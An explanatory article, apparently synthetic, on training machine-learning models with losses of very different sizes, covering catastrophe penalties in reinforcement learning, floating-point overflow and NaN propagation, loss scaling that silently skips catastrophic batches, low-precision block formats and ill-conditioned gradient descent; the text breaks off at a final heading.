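# Training with losses of very different sizes, including infinite penalties for catastrophic outcomes

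## How losses come to differ by many orders of magnitude

Machine-learning models learn by reducing their loss, a number that measures how far their behaviour is from what the designer asked for. In many projects the loss is a sum of parts of very different sizes. A driving model might have a loss near 1 for jerky steering or slow progress, and a loss of a million, or infinity, for a crash. Such a wide range can make training diverge or stall. The usual fixes mostly shrink the large part, which can produce a model that trains smoothly but no longer learns to avoid the crash.

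### Loss, gradient and step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. Training improves the parameters a little at a time. At each step the computer draws a small random sample of the training data, a mini-batch, and works out the loss on it. It also works out the gradient: a vector with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up. Then it moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction. With θ for the parameters, g for the gradient and α for the learning rate (the factor that turns a gradient into a step), the rule is

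θ_new = θ − αg

This is stochastic gradient descent, called "stochastic" because the random mini-batch makes g a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. The estimate is right on average, but that is less reassuring when a few batches contribute most of the average.

Reinforcement learning uses the same methods when there is no list of correct answers. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains the standard set-up for robotic cars. The learning program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash 100 steps ahead is reduced to about 37% of its full size.

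Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and a penalty is a negative reward. Policy-gradient methods, a common family, compute each episode's gradient estimate by multiplying its return by a vector that points towards making the episode's actions more likely. If the same episode had a return of −1,000,000 instead of −1, its gradient estimate would be a million times as long.

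### Why the ratio matters more than the size

Multiplying the whole loss by 1,000 multiplies every entry of the gradient by 1,000, so the step becomes α × 1,000g. Dividing the learning rate by 1,000 then restores the original training run exactly, at least in theory, since computers' number formats have a limited range. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't affect training, because a constant has zero gradient. Even a penalty of a million has no effect if the model incurs it whatever it does. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that it is hard to choose a step size without knowing the overall size of the loss, but one well-chosen learning rate can correct for it.

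When one part of the loss is 1,000 times larger than another, no single learning rate suits both, because the same rate multiplies both parts. A rate that suits the large part makes the small part learn 1,000 times too slowly, while a rate that suits the small part makes the large part's steps 1,000 times too long.

Much smaller ratios can also harm training. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on several kinds of task at once, drawing equally from each. In a mix of three mathematics tasks, simple arithmetic produced squared gradient lengths up to 33 times those of the others. Arithmetic was therefore in effect training at a learning rate up to 5.7 times higher (the square root of 33). Lowering the shared rate to keep arithmetic stable would make the other tasks learn too slowly.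 Arithmetic also showed the smallest gains of the three in the second half of training, so its larger gradients did not mean that it had the most left to learn.

*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) separates the two effects more cleanly in an experiment with three synthetic data sources of different scales. When the loss depended on the scale of the data, the model learned the largest-scale source first and the smallest last. This spread in learning times persisted in a control that matched the gradients for length. It also persisted under Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its past gradient size and so cancels any factor common to the whole loss. With a loss that ignored scale, the model trained with Adam reached the target on all three sources in about 10 steps. The paper attributes the disparity to the composition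 of the batch gradient, whereas the learning rate, gradient clipping (shrinking a gradient that exceeds a set size) and adaptive optimisers all act on its magnitude.

### Four sources of a wide range

**Terms added with unequal weights.** A designer who wants a robot arm to be accurate and gentle might add the position error to a million times the contact force. Often the imbalance comes from the terms' units rather than from anyone's choice. The standard example is physics-informed neural networks, which learn both to fit data and to satisfy a differential equation. Their data loss compares solutions while their equation loss compares derivatives, and *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) describes the two as having "different units".

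The range can be extreme even within one such term. *A Unified Weighted-Loss Physics-Informed Neural Network for Boundary Layer Problems* (2026) treats equations whose solutions change abruptly in thin layers, with a width that depends on a small number ε. The squared error in these layers grows like 1/ε², so it is of the order of a million at ε = 0.001. The paper corrects for this with a weight of order ε² inside the layers and of order 1 elsewhere. If an imbalance between terms is left uncorrected, the gradients of a dominant term suppress the updates from the others, and convergence becomes slow or unstable, according to *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026).

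It is harder to establish how much balancing helps. Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026), in *D2ML*, trained a drug-discovery model on three stages of laboratory testing, each with its own loss. At the middle stage, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.40 with balanced losses and 0.34 without. But the two versions also differed in architecture and tuning, so the researchers do not attribute the improvement to balancing alone.

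A few rare examples can have far larger losses than the rest. A model that forecasts electricity demand may be off by 1 unit on a normal day and by 1,000 on the day of a blackout. With a squared error, the blackout day has a million times the loss, and its gradient with respect to the forecast is 1,000 times as large. Such days can be the most useful data in the set rather than noise. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) describes training runs in which a few mini-batches give large and quite informative gradients, but only rarely.

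Losses can differ greatly in size because the targets being predicted do. A program that learns to play Atari games by predicting future score gets rewards between −1 and +1 in Pong, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that under a squared loss, the updates to a network's lower layers depend on the square of the target's magnitude, so targets 1,600 times larger would make those updates about 2.6 million times larger.

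**Penalties meant to be infinite.** A designer wants to give a delivery drone a reward of 1 for each parcel and minus infinity for flying into a crowd, but enters −1,000,000 for the crowd because the software needs a finite number. Unlike an error that is large only because it was measured in millimetres instead of metres, this penalty is large because the outcome is catastrophic, so rescaling it loses information. *Solving Hamiltonian Constraint Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, divides each loss term by a running average of its own past values, which brings terms several orders of magnitude apart to a comparable scale. This is sensible for an equation, but applied to the drone, it would make flying into a crowd count about as much as delivering a parcel late.

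### A one-parameter example

The conflict shows up in a model with a single parameter x, which can range from −1 to 1. A higher x means that the model takes some risky shortcut more often. On ordinary batches the shortcut saves time: the loss is −x, the gradient is −1, and each step pushes x up with strength 1 (times the learning rate). A fraction p of batches contains a catastrophe that the shortcut caused. There the loss is Cx, the gradient is C, and the step pushes x down with strength C. The average push towards the shortcut is

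(1 − p) − pC

and training should move away from the shortcut whenever pC exceeds 1 − p. For small p, that means a C of roughly 1/p or more.

If p is one in a million, a penalty strength of C = 100,000 still leaves an average push of about +0.9 towards the shortcut. At C = 1,000,000, the penalty and the everyday push almost cancel. At C = 2,000,000, the average is about −1, which is as strong as the everyday push but away from the shortcut.

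Individual steps can be badly behaved even when their average is correct. With C at two million, an average of 999,999 batches in every million push the wrong way, and the whole correction arrives in one step. At a learning rate of 0.001, that step would be 2,000 units long, in a range only 2 units wide. A learning rate of 0.0000005 reduces it to 1 unit, but then each ordinary batch moves x by only half a millionth of a unit. A run of a million batches also has about a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case every batch pushes the model toward the shortcut.

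Reddi and colleagues use nearly the same construction in a proof about Adam. Their gradient is C with probability p = (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise, so the average loss has a small positive slope δ and is lowest at x = −1.

The example holds p fixed, but in reinforcement learning p depends on what the model does. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to predict the return of each action. Even in toy environments, these could run into thousands of catastrophes before learning to avoid them. Once they had learned, almost no catastrophes appeared in the training data, so the network's predictions about them became less accurate and the policy could drift back to causing them.

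### Why a designer would ask for a million, or for infinity

Training optimises an average, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare large loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car learning to overtake. An ordinary trip gets a reward between −1 and 1, depending on whether the manoeuvre succeeds and how smooth it is, and an accident gets −r. If accidents have probability p, they contribute −pr to the expected return. When p is far below 1/r, this contribution is negligible, and a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one. To hold accidents to a probability of p, the designer needs an r much larger than 1/p. The researchers' target for p is one in a billion, so r must be far above a billion. But the variance of the return grows roughly as pr², which they warn makes it difficult even to estimate the objective, let alone its gradient.

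The threshold also depends on other details of the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty from the range of ordinary rewards, the discount factor and the maximum number of steps between an action that makes an unsafe state inevitable and the unsafe state itself.

If the penalty C is finite, the shortcut is still worth taking when the probability p of catastrophe is small enough. If C is infinite, pC exceeds 1 − p for every p above zero, so the designer does not need to know p. This is close to how people talk about catastrophes. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an outcome too bad to accept "even a single time", and assumes that some policies can avoid it whatever the environment does. Developers of current systems state similar requirements. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models,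 published in January 2026, relies mostly on judgement but includes some "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviours in which Claude should never engage. These constraints describe what Anthropic wants from the model, which does not imply that the training code contains an infinite number.

### Two tests for a workaround

A workaround has to keep training stable, which means that the parameters stay finite, no single step undoes what earlier steps achieved, and the small losses still go down. It also has to preserve the preference between outcomes, so if the original objective ranks the careful policy above the reckless one, the repaired objective must do so too. For the one-parameter model, this means that the average push keeps its sign.

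Stability alone is easy to achieve. Deleting every batch that contains a catastrophe makes training perfectly smooth, but x climbs to 1. Less obvious versions of the same mistake occur in practice. The original Atari program limited all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so eating a 1,600-point ghost counted the same as earning a single point. This let one set of training settings work for many games, but van Hasselt and colleagues object that the program then maximises how often it scores instead of how much, and sometimes plays in a qualitatively different way.

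Changing the objective can also be harmless under specific conditions. Lipton and colleagues add a penalty for states that a second network judges to be close to a catastrophe. They prove that the best policy stays the same if the catastrophe labels contain no errors, the danger zone around catastrophes has the right width and the added penalty is exactly zero outside it. The best policy never incurs the penalty because it never enters the danger zone. If the second network is only roughly accurate, some safe states are penalized too, and the proof no longer applies.

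## What computer arithmetic does with very large and infinite losses

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fraction and a power of two. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine its precision. Because the number of fraction bits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In float32, the standard 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart just above 1 and 64 apart near a billion.

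Shorter formats save memory and time. Two of them, bfloat16 and float16, use 16 bits. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the choice between them as a trade-off, because bfloat16 has the same exponent range as float32, while float16 has a much smaller range but finer precision. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) set out two common 8-bit formats, E5M2 and E4M3, in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*. The names give the number of exponent and fraction bits.

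| Format | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap just above 1 (relative precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^−45 | 0.00000012 |
| bfloat16 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.2 × 10^−41 | 0.0078 |
| float16 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 0.00098 |
| E5M2 (8-bit) | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 0.25 |
| E4M3 (8-bit) | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |

A penalty of a million fits in float32 and bfloat16 but is too large for the other three.

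### Overflow, absorption and underflow

If a forecast is off by 300 units, the squared error is 90,000, which exceeds float16's limit of 65,504, so the computer stores infinity. This is called overflow, and in float16 it happens when squaring any error of 256 or more. In bfloat16 the same squared error becomes 90,112, only about 0.1% too high.

E4M3 has no code for infinity, so the result of an overflow depends on the implementation. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, reports that an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under one convention and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation) under another. The standard permits both. A NaN shows that something went wrong, but 448 could be mistaken for an ordinary result.

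Adding a small number to a much larger one can leave the larger one unchanged, which is called absorption. If a float32 program adds a task loss of 0.5 to a penalty of 10^9, the result is exactly 10^9, because the next float32 number is 64 higher and 0.5 is less than half of that gap. The result also depends on the order of addition. Adding a thousand losses of 0.5 to the penalty one at a time leaves it at 10^9, but adding them to each other first gives 500, and the total then rounds to 1,000,000,512.

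Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, give the general rule that b disappears from a + b if the exponent of a exceeds that of b by at least p, the number of significant bits. In float32, p is 24. The exponents of 10^9 and 0.5 are 29 and −1, a difference of 30, so a task loss of 0.5 disappears when added to a penalty of 10^9. A penalty of a million is less of a problem in float32, where the gap between adjacent numbers at that size is 1/16. In bfloat16 the gap is 4,096, and a task loss of 1,000 would disappear.

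Numbers that are too small underflow to zero. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 6 × 10^−8, so a gradient of 10^−8 becomes 0 and doesn't update the parameter.

### When absorption reaches the gradient

The gradient can be unharmed even when rounding hides the task loss in the training log, leaving a total of exactly 1,000,000,000. Training programs compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through each operation and multiplies the derivatives along the way. The derivative of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1, whatever the size of the terms, so the task loss and the penalty each start their own backward calculation with a factor of 1. The rounding in the total doesn't affect either calculation. Logging the terms separately fixes the display.

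The computer adds the gradients from the penalty and the task at any parameter that affects both. If the penalty contributes 10^9 and the task contributes 0.5, the sum rounds to 10^9. Losing the 0.5 hardly matters for a single step, since the penalty would dominate anyway. It matters more when large contributions cancel. If one example gives +10^9, another gives −10^9 and the task gives 0.5, the true sum is 0.5, but adding the 0.5 to either large number first gives 0. Parameters that affect only the task keep their full gradient.

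Absorption can also happen when the optimiser adds a step to a parameter. At the lower learning rate in the one-parameter model above, each ordinary batch moved x by only half a millionth. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are 0.004 apart, so if x were at 0.5, ordinary batches would not move it at all, while the step from a catastrophe would take full effect. In this case the error favours caution, but the model would stop learning the everyday task.

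*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) solved the same problem for ordinary losses by keeping a master copy of the parameters in float32. The model computes with a 16-bit copy, and the optimiser updates the master. Without the master copy, a Mandarin speech model lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. About 5% of its weight gradients were too small for float16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends float32 master weights and calls them essential for reinforcement learning, although short fine-tuning runs with a high learning rate often work without them.

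### How one infinity becomes NaN

In floating-point arithmetic, adding any finite number to infinity gives infinity, and dividing a finite number by infinity gives zero. Infinity minus infinity, infinity divided by infinity and zero times infinity have no defined answer, so they give NaN ("not a number"). Almost any calculation with a NaN gives another NaN. If a NaN reaches the gradient of a shared parameter, the next update makes that parameter NaN, and soon every prediction is NaN.

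Reinforcement-learning programs often subtract the average return of a batch from each return to make the gradient less noisy. If three episodes have returns of 1, 2 and −∞, their average is −∞. Subtracting it gives +∞ for each of the two safe episodes and NaN ("not a number") for the catastrophe, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

**Zero times infinity.** Suppose a loss is an infinite weight times the amount by which the model breaks a safety limit. For a safe example, that amount is zero, and ∞ × 0 is NaN, so even a batch with no catastrophe ruins the model. Multiplying an infinite loss by a probability of zero also gives NaN.

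Zero times infinity can also arise in a branch of the program whose result is never used. For example, a function might return log(s) if s is positive and 0 otherwise. At s = 0 it correctly returns 0, but many programs compute both branches and then select one. During backpropagation, the unused branch receives a gradient of 0, which the program multiplies by the derivative of log(s). That derivative is 1/s, which is infinite at s = 0, so the gradient is NaN even though the loss is finite.

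Even specialists can make this kind of error. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) made it in the first version of their code for *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, which presents corrected versions of two basic functions. Maaz (2026) found the error by feeding the code random inputs and checking that its gradients had the right properties, a method he describes in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The code took the logarithm of a sum s and later exponentiated it to recover s. When s was 0, the output was right but the gradient was NaN. Replacing these steps with log(1 + s), whose derivative at s = 0 is 1, fixed the error. Barron and colleagues write in an erratum that an "over-eager agent" apparently introduced it while simplifying the code for the paper, and that their results came from a version without it.

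**A fully masked row.** The function in question, softmax, turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

probability of k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Softmax turns a logit of −∞ into a probability of exactly zero, as long as at least one other logit is finite. Programmers use this infinite penalty to mask options, for instance to keep a language model from using later words in a text, or to forbid an action. If every logit is −∞, the exponentials sum to zero and softmax computes 0/0. The usual stable version first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, so it computes −∞ minus −∞. Both versions return NaN for every option.

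Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In float32, if the correct answer's logit is about 104 below the largest, its probability underflows to zero and the computed loss is −log 0 = ∞, although the exact loss is only about 104.

### Standard repairs and their limits

The logarithm problem has a nearly free solution. Instead of computing the probability and then taking its logarithm, a program can compute the loss directly from the logits:

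loss = −z_correct + z_max + log Σ e^(z_k − z_max)

This is the log-sum-exp method. Every exponent is now zero or negative, so nothing overflows. Without the subtraction, e^z overflows once z passes about 88 in float32 or about 11 in float16. *DeepStability* (2022), a study of numerical faults in deep-learning software, shows both ways the plain formula can fail. Logits of 10, 100 and 1,000 make the sum infinite, and logits of −1,000, −10,000 and −1,000,000 make it zero.

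Log-sum-exp also preserves the gradient when the loss is large. If the correct answer has a logit of 0 and a wrong one has a logit of 200, the loss is 200 and the gradient pushes the two logits together with strength 1. A cruder fix sets a floor on the probability, say 10^−8, before taking the logarithm, which caps the loss at about 18. Below the floor, the capped loss is flat, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the cases it gets most badly wrong.

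A program can fix masked branches by making the input safe before the risky operation. If it needs log(s) only for positive s, it can replace any s that isn't positive with 1, take the logarithm, and discard the unwanted results. Both branches then have finite derivatives, and zero times a finite number is zero. Replacing NaNs with zeros afterwards also lets training continue, but the affected examples then contribute nothing, and with a catastrophe penalty they may be the important ones.

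The most common substitute for infinity is a large finite constant. Many programs mask with −10^9 instead of −∞, which avoids the NaN in a fully masked row. But in float16 the constant overflows to −∞. In float32, adding −10^9 to ordinary logits rounds away the differences between them, so a fully masked row gives every option the same probability. If the options are actions, the program will choose a forbidden one at random without any error message. The case where no action is permitted needs separate handling, such as an emergency stop.

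### Softmax collapse and the spikes that follow it

Log-sum-exp prevents overflow but not absorption. When the correct answer has by far the largest logit, the sum is 1 plus a very small number, which can be lost to rounding. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient on that answer's logit are both zero.

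The threshold follows from the format. Let m be the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others (more exactly, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others). The denominator is then 1 + e^(−m). With b significant bits, Maaz shows, this rounds to 1 when e^(−m) is below 2^(−b), that is, when

m > b ln 2

This gives about 5.5 in bfloat16, 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in float64. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, use 23 ln 2, or about 16, for float32 because they count the whole gap above 1, while Maaz counts half of it. A margin of 16 corresponds to a ratio of e^16, or about nine million.

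Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, with the first answer correct. The standard float32 functions return a loss of zero and a gradient of zero on the correct logit, where the true gradient is about −3 × 10^−8. The functions still return a gradient of about 1.5 × 10^−8 on each wrong logit, because they compute these values without adding them to 1.

Prieto and colleagues studied softmax collapse in small networks learning arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers modulo 113. These networks often memorize the training examples first and only much later learn to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. Without regularization (measures such as shrinking the weights a little at each step), progress on new examples stopped when softmax collapse began, which happened sooner in float32 than in float64. Deliberately setting the correct answers' gradients to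 zero stopped progress similarly. Replacing softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially let the networks learn to solve new examples.

Liu and colleagues found that collapse can do more than stop learning. Long training runs sometimes show "slingshots": the loss sits near zero, jumps to the level of random guessing, and falls again. They trace the jumps to the missing gradient. In exact arithmetic the gradients on all the logits add up to zero, so the average of the final layer's weight vectors, one per answer, stays where it is. After collapse only the wrong answers contribute. The sum is now positive, and the average weight vector drifts in the direction opposite to the average feature vector (the input to the final layer). This drift in turn pushes the features the other way, which makes the next drift larger. Under some assumptions about the geometry of a well-trained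 network, both averages grow by a factor of

1 + αε/√K

at each step. Here α is the learning rate, ε is the probability left on the wrong answers and K is the number of answers. The growth eventually reduces the margin of some examples to below the threshold, and their gradient returns all at once. Adam takes larger steps after a long run of tiny gradients, so the update is about 50 times as large as the one before it, and the loss jumps.

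The clearest evidence is that the spikes disappeared when the researchers kept the model's parameters in float32 and converted only the logits to float64 for the loss calculation. Keeping all logits within 100 of each other, which prevents underflow, made no difference, so absorption was the cause. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero also removed the spikes.

Barron and colleagues fix the gradient formula. Standard code computes the gradient on the correct logit as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which rounds to zero when m is large. The equivalent expression −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) keeps the small number in the numerator, so it isn't rounded away. In one arithmetic task without regularization, a spike cut accuracy on new examples from 61% to 23% with the standard loss, while accuracy with the repaired loss reached 85%. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero did worse in their tests, with accuracy below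 50% at some Adam settings, because it restores only a small share of the missing gradient to the correct logit.

It is less clear how much this matters for large models. The spikes appeared in all 20 of Liu and colleagues' image-classification runs with four types of network, but not with a fifth, ResNet18. Those runs used the whole dataset at every step. With batches of 256, about half of the examples in one network still collapsed after a million steps, but the loss didn't spike. In a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Yet the logits grew more with float64, averaging 498 against 183, which the researchers attribute to the uneven frequency of words. Barron and colleagues also consider such extreme margins uncommon in standard large-scale training.

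Softmax collapse affects examples that the model already gets right with high confidence, while an example it gets confidently wrong keeps a gradient near 1. For a catastrophe penalty, overflow and the mechanisms that handle it are therefore more dangerous than softmax collapse.

### Loss scaling and the steps it skips

Float16 has more range than it needs for large gradients and too little for small ones. Narang and colleagues plotted the gradients of an object-detection network and found many below the smallest float16 number, while much of the upper range went unused. Their solution, loss scaling, multiplies the loss by a constant before backpropagation, which multiplies every gradient by the same constant. Training this network diverged without scaling, but a factor of 8 was enough for it to score 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in float32. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision*,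 every first-layer gradient underflowed without scaling, and more than a third still did with a factor of 65,536.

The modern version adjusts the factor S during training. Combining the descriptions in Narang and colleagues and in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a step runs as follows:

1. Copy the float32 master weights into float16 and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the loss by S, for example 32,768.
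3. Run backpropagation in float16, which gives gradients S times too large.
4. Look for infinities and NaNs among the gradients. If there are any, skip the update, reduce S and move on to the next batch.
5. Otherwise divide the gradients by S, apply any clipping, and update the master weights.
6. After a set number of steps without an overflow, increase S.

Skipping the update protects the model, since an infinite gradient would irreversibly damage the weights. Skipping does little harm if overflows are unrelated to what the batch contains, but with a catastrophe penalty, overflows are closely related to the batch's contents.

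In the one-parameter model, the gradient is −1 on ordinary batches and two million on the one batch in a million that contains a catastrophe. At S = 32,768, any gradient above 2 overflows. Ordinary batches pass, but the catastrophic batch produces an infinity, so the program skips that step. If the program halves S after each skipped step, it would need 20 halvings before a gradient of two million fits into float16. But if S doubles again after, say, 2,000 clean steps, it recovers long before the next catastrophe. The program therefore skips every catastrophic batch, and x climbs to 1 just as if someone had deleted those batches from the data. The only sign of this in the training log is one skipped step in a million, a rate most engineers would consider excellent.

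An infinite penalty that reaches the gradient fails at every value of S, so the program always skips the batch. For a finite penalty, the program could repeat the batch with a smaller S or compute the penalty's gradient separately in float32. At the least, it should record which batches it skips.

Training in bfloat16 avoids the problem because bfloat16 has float32's range. It doesn't need loss scaling, and a gradient of two million fits easily. But its coarser precision makes absorption worse. Very large penalties can also still cause overflow when the gradient's length is computed, because this involves squaring the gradient's entries, and in float32 the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10^19 is infinite. If a clipping routine then divides the gradient by this infinite length, every finite entry becomes zero.

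### Shared scales in 8-bit and 4-bit training

Micikevicius and colleagues warn that skipping becomes impractical in 8 bits because the narrow range would cause far too many overflows. They recommend choosing a scale for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) so that its largest entry lands near the format's maximum. Finite values that are still too large saturate, becoming the largest value available, but an infinity in the original becomes NaN in E4M3.

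When a whole tensor shares one scale, a single outlier determines the precision of all the other entries. If a gradient tensor in E4M3 has one entry of two million and the rest near 1, the scale that fits the large entry reduces the others to about 0.0002, which rounds to zero. Recent systems therefore give each small block its own scale. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used blocks of 1 × 128 for values passed between layers and 128 × 128 for weights, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). In trials on two model sizes, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found a loss within 0.25% of bfloat16's. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports a difference within the same limit for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, over 900 billion tokens of training. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) notes that small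 blocks require more stored scales and more complex code.

Four-bit formats take this further. Apart from signs, the common one can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a format with one 8-bit scale for every 16 values and a float32 scale for the whole tensor. With ordinary rounding, any value below about 4% of the largest in its block becomes zero. Two techniques soften this:

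- **Hadamard transforms** mix the values in a block by adding and subtracting them, which spreads an outlier over all of them. This works for moderate outliers. An entry of two million in a block of 16 would become 16 entries of about 500,000, and 4-bit rounding would still erase neighbours near 1.
- **Stochastic rounding** rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that this holds only before saturation. In the block above, without the transform, a value of 1 would become about 167,000 six times in a million and zero otherwise.

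NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way, and it scored 62.58% on a demanding knowledge test, against 62.62% for an 8-bit version. Training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits, so NVIDIA kept about 16% of those layers in higher precision. It also kept softmax, the output layer and the master weights in 16 or 32 bits. This was ordinary language-model training with no catastrophe penalty, so it provides little evidence about outliers a million times larger than their neighbours.

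A block's scale also has a limited range. In NVIDIA's format the largest scale is about 230,000 times the smallest, so a catastrophe whose gradient is two million times larger than the ordinary ones could turn whole blocks elsewhere in the tensor to zero. An infinity can also destroy a whole block. In the related "microscaling" formats, the shared scale has no code for infinity, and if it becomes NaN, so do all 32 values in the block, as *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) specifies.

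Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, widen the scale's range by using its sign bit, which is always zero, as an extra exponent bit. The wider range lets them measure each tensor's maximum only once every 50 steps. In single runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, with the new format simulated in software, their method gave a lower validation loss than NVIDIA's.

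Between measurements, a tensor can grow to about 137 times its last recorded maximum before its blocks saturate, which is ample for ordinary training. But if a catastrophe between measurements multiplies the largest gradient by two million, the format cuts that gradient to about 137 times the old maximum. No overflow occurs and the program skips nothing. In the one-parameter model, a penalty strength of 137 on one batch in a million barely changes the average push towards the shortcut.

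## Why one dominant term makes gradient descent diverge or crawl

Even with perfect arithmetic, a loss whose terms differ by a factor of a million is hard to train on. A model with two parameters, x and y, is enough to show why. Its loss is

x²/2 + (w/2)y²

The first term is the loss on the everyday task, and the second is a penalty with weight w. The two terms don't conflict, since both are lowest at zero.

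### The stability limit and the condition number

The gradient is x for the first parameter and wy for the second, so a step with learning rate α gives

x_new = (1 − α)x

y_new = (1 − αw)y

Every step multiplies y by the same factor, 1 − αw. For y to shrink, this factor must lie between −1 and 1, which requires

α < 2/w

Above this stability limit, each step overshoots zero and lands further away on the other side. With w = 10^6, the limit is 0.000002. At a learning rate of 0.000003 the factor is −2, so y doubles and changes sign at every step. Starting from y = 1, the loss overflows float32 after 55 steps.

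Below the limit, y converges, but x hardly moves. After t steps, x is about e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it takes 1/α steps to fall to 37%. Since α must be below 2/w, that is more than w/2 steps. At α = 0.000001, y reaches zero in a single step, while x needs a million steps to fall to 37% and 4.6 million to fall to 1%. After 10,000 steps, the model would incur no penalty but would have covered only 1% of the distance on its actual task. Lowering the learning rate therefore preserves the preference between outcomes, but the small loss barely goes down.

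Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as a parameter moves. Here it is 1 for x and w for y. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, so it equals w. The number of steps that plain gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the condition number. Multiplying the whole loss by 1,000 multiplies both curvatures by 1,000, so the condition number stays the same.

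In a larger model the curvatures form a matrix, the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent moves independently along each of its eigenvectors, just as it does along x and y here. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1, where the learning rate limit is 0.1, so gradient descent converges at 0.09 and diverges at 0.11. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/w, which is less than double. It helps more with speed. With ideal settings, the number of steps on a quadratic grows with the square root of the condition number, so a condition number of a million slows training by a factor of about a thousand instead of a million. Classical penalty methods enforce a constraint by raising w, which slows them down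 because it raises the condition number.

This assumes that the heavy term is present in every batch. If it appears in one batch in a million, then at a learning rate of 0.001, the step on the one batch that contains it multiplies y by −999. Yet any rate below 2 would appear safe if calculated from the average loss, because the term's average curvature is only 1.

### Exploding gradients and cliffs

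A loss can also become extremely steep even when none of its terms has a large weight. The classic example is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same parameters at each step. Backpropagation multiplies together one matrix of derivatives per time step, and over many steps the product tends to either vanish or explode.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one linear unit. If each step multiplies the state by r, then after t steps the state is r^t times its initial value, and its derivative with respect to r is t·r^(t−1) times that value. Over 100 steps, starting from 1, the derivative is about 0.003 at r = 0.9 and 1.25 million at r = 1.1. The second derivative also explodes. The researchers therefore expect the loss surface to have steep walls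 next to fairly flat ground. They plot such a surface for a single-unit network trained to reach a target after 50 steps. In nonlinear networks, a tiny change in a parameter can create a wall by making the state settle somewhere completely different.

A step taken at a steep wall in the loss surface can throw the parameters far across the valley and undo earlier progress. Gradient clipping was proposed to prevent this, and *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) says it should have no effect most of the time if the walls occupy only very small regions. The gradient's length at such a wall reflects the network's repeated multiplication, whereas with a catastrophe penalty the designer uses that length to encode how bad an outcome is.

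### Training at the edge of stability

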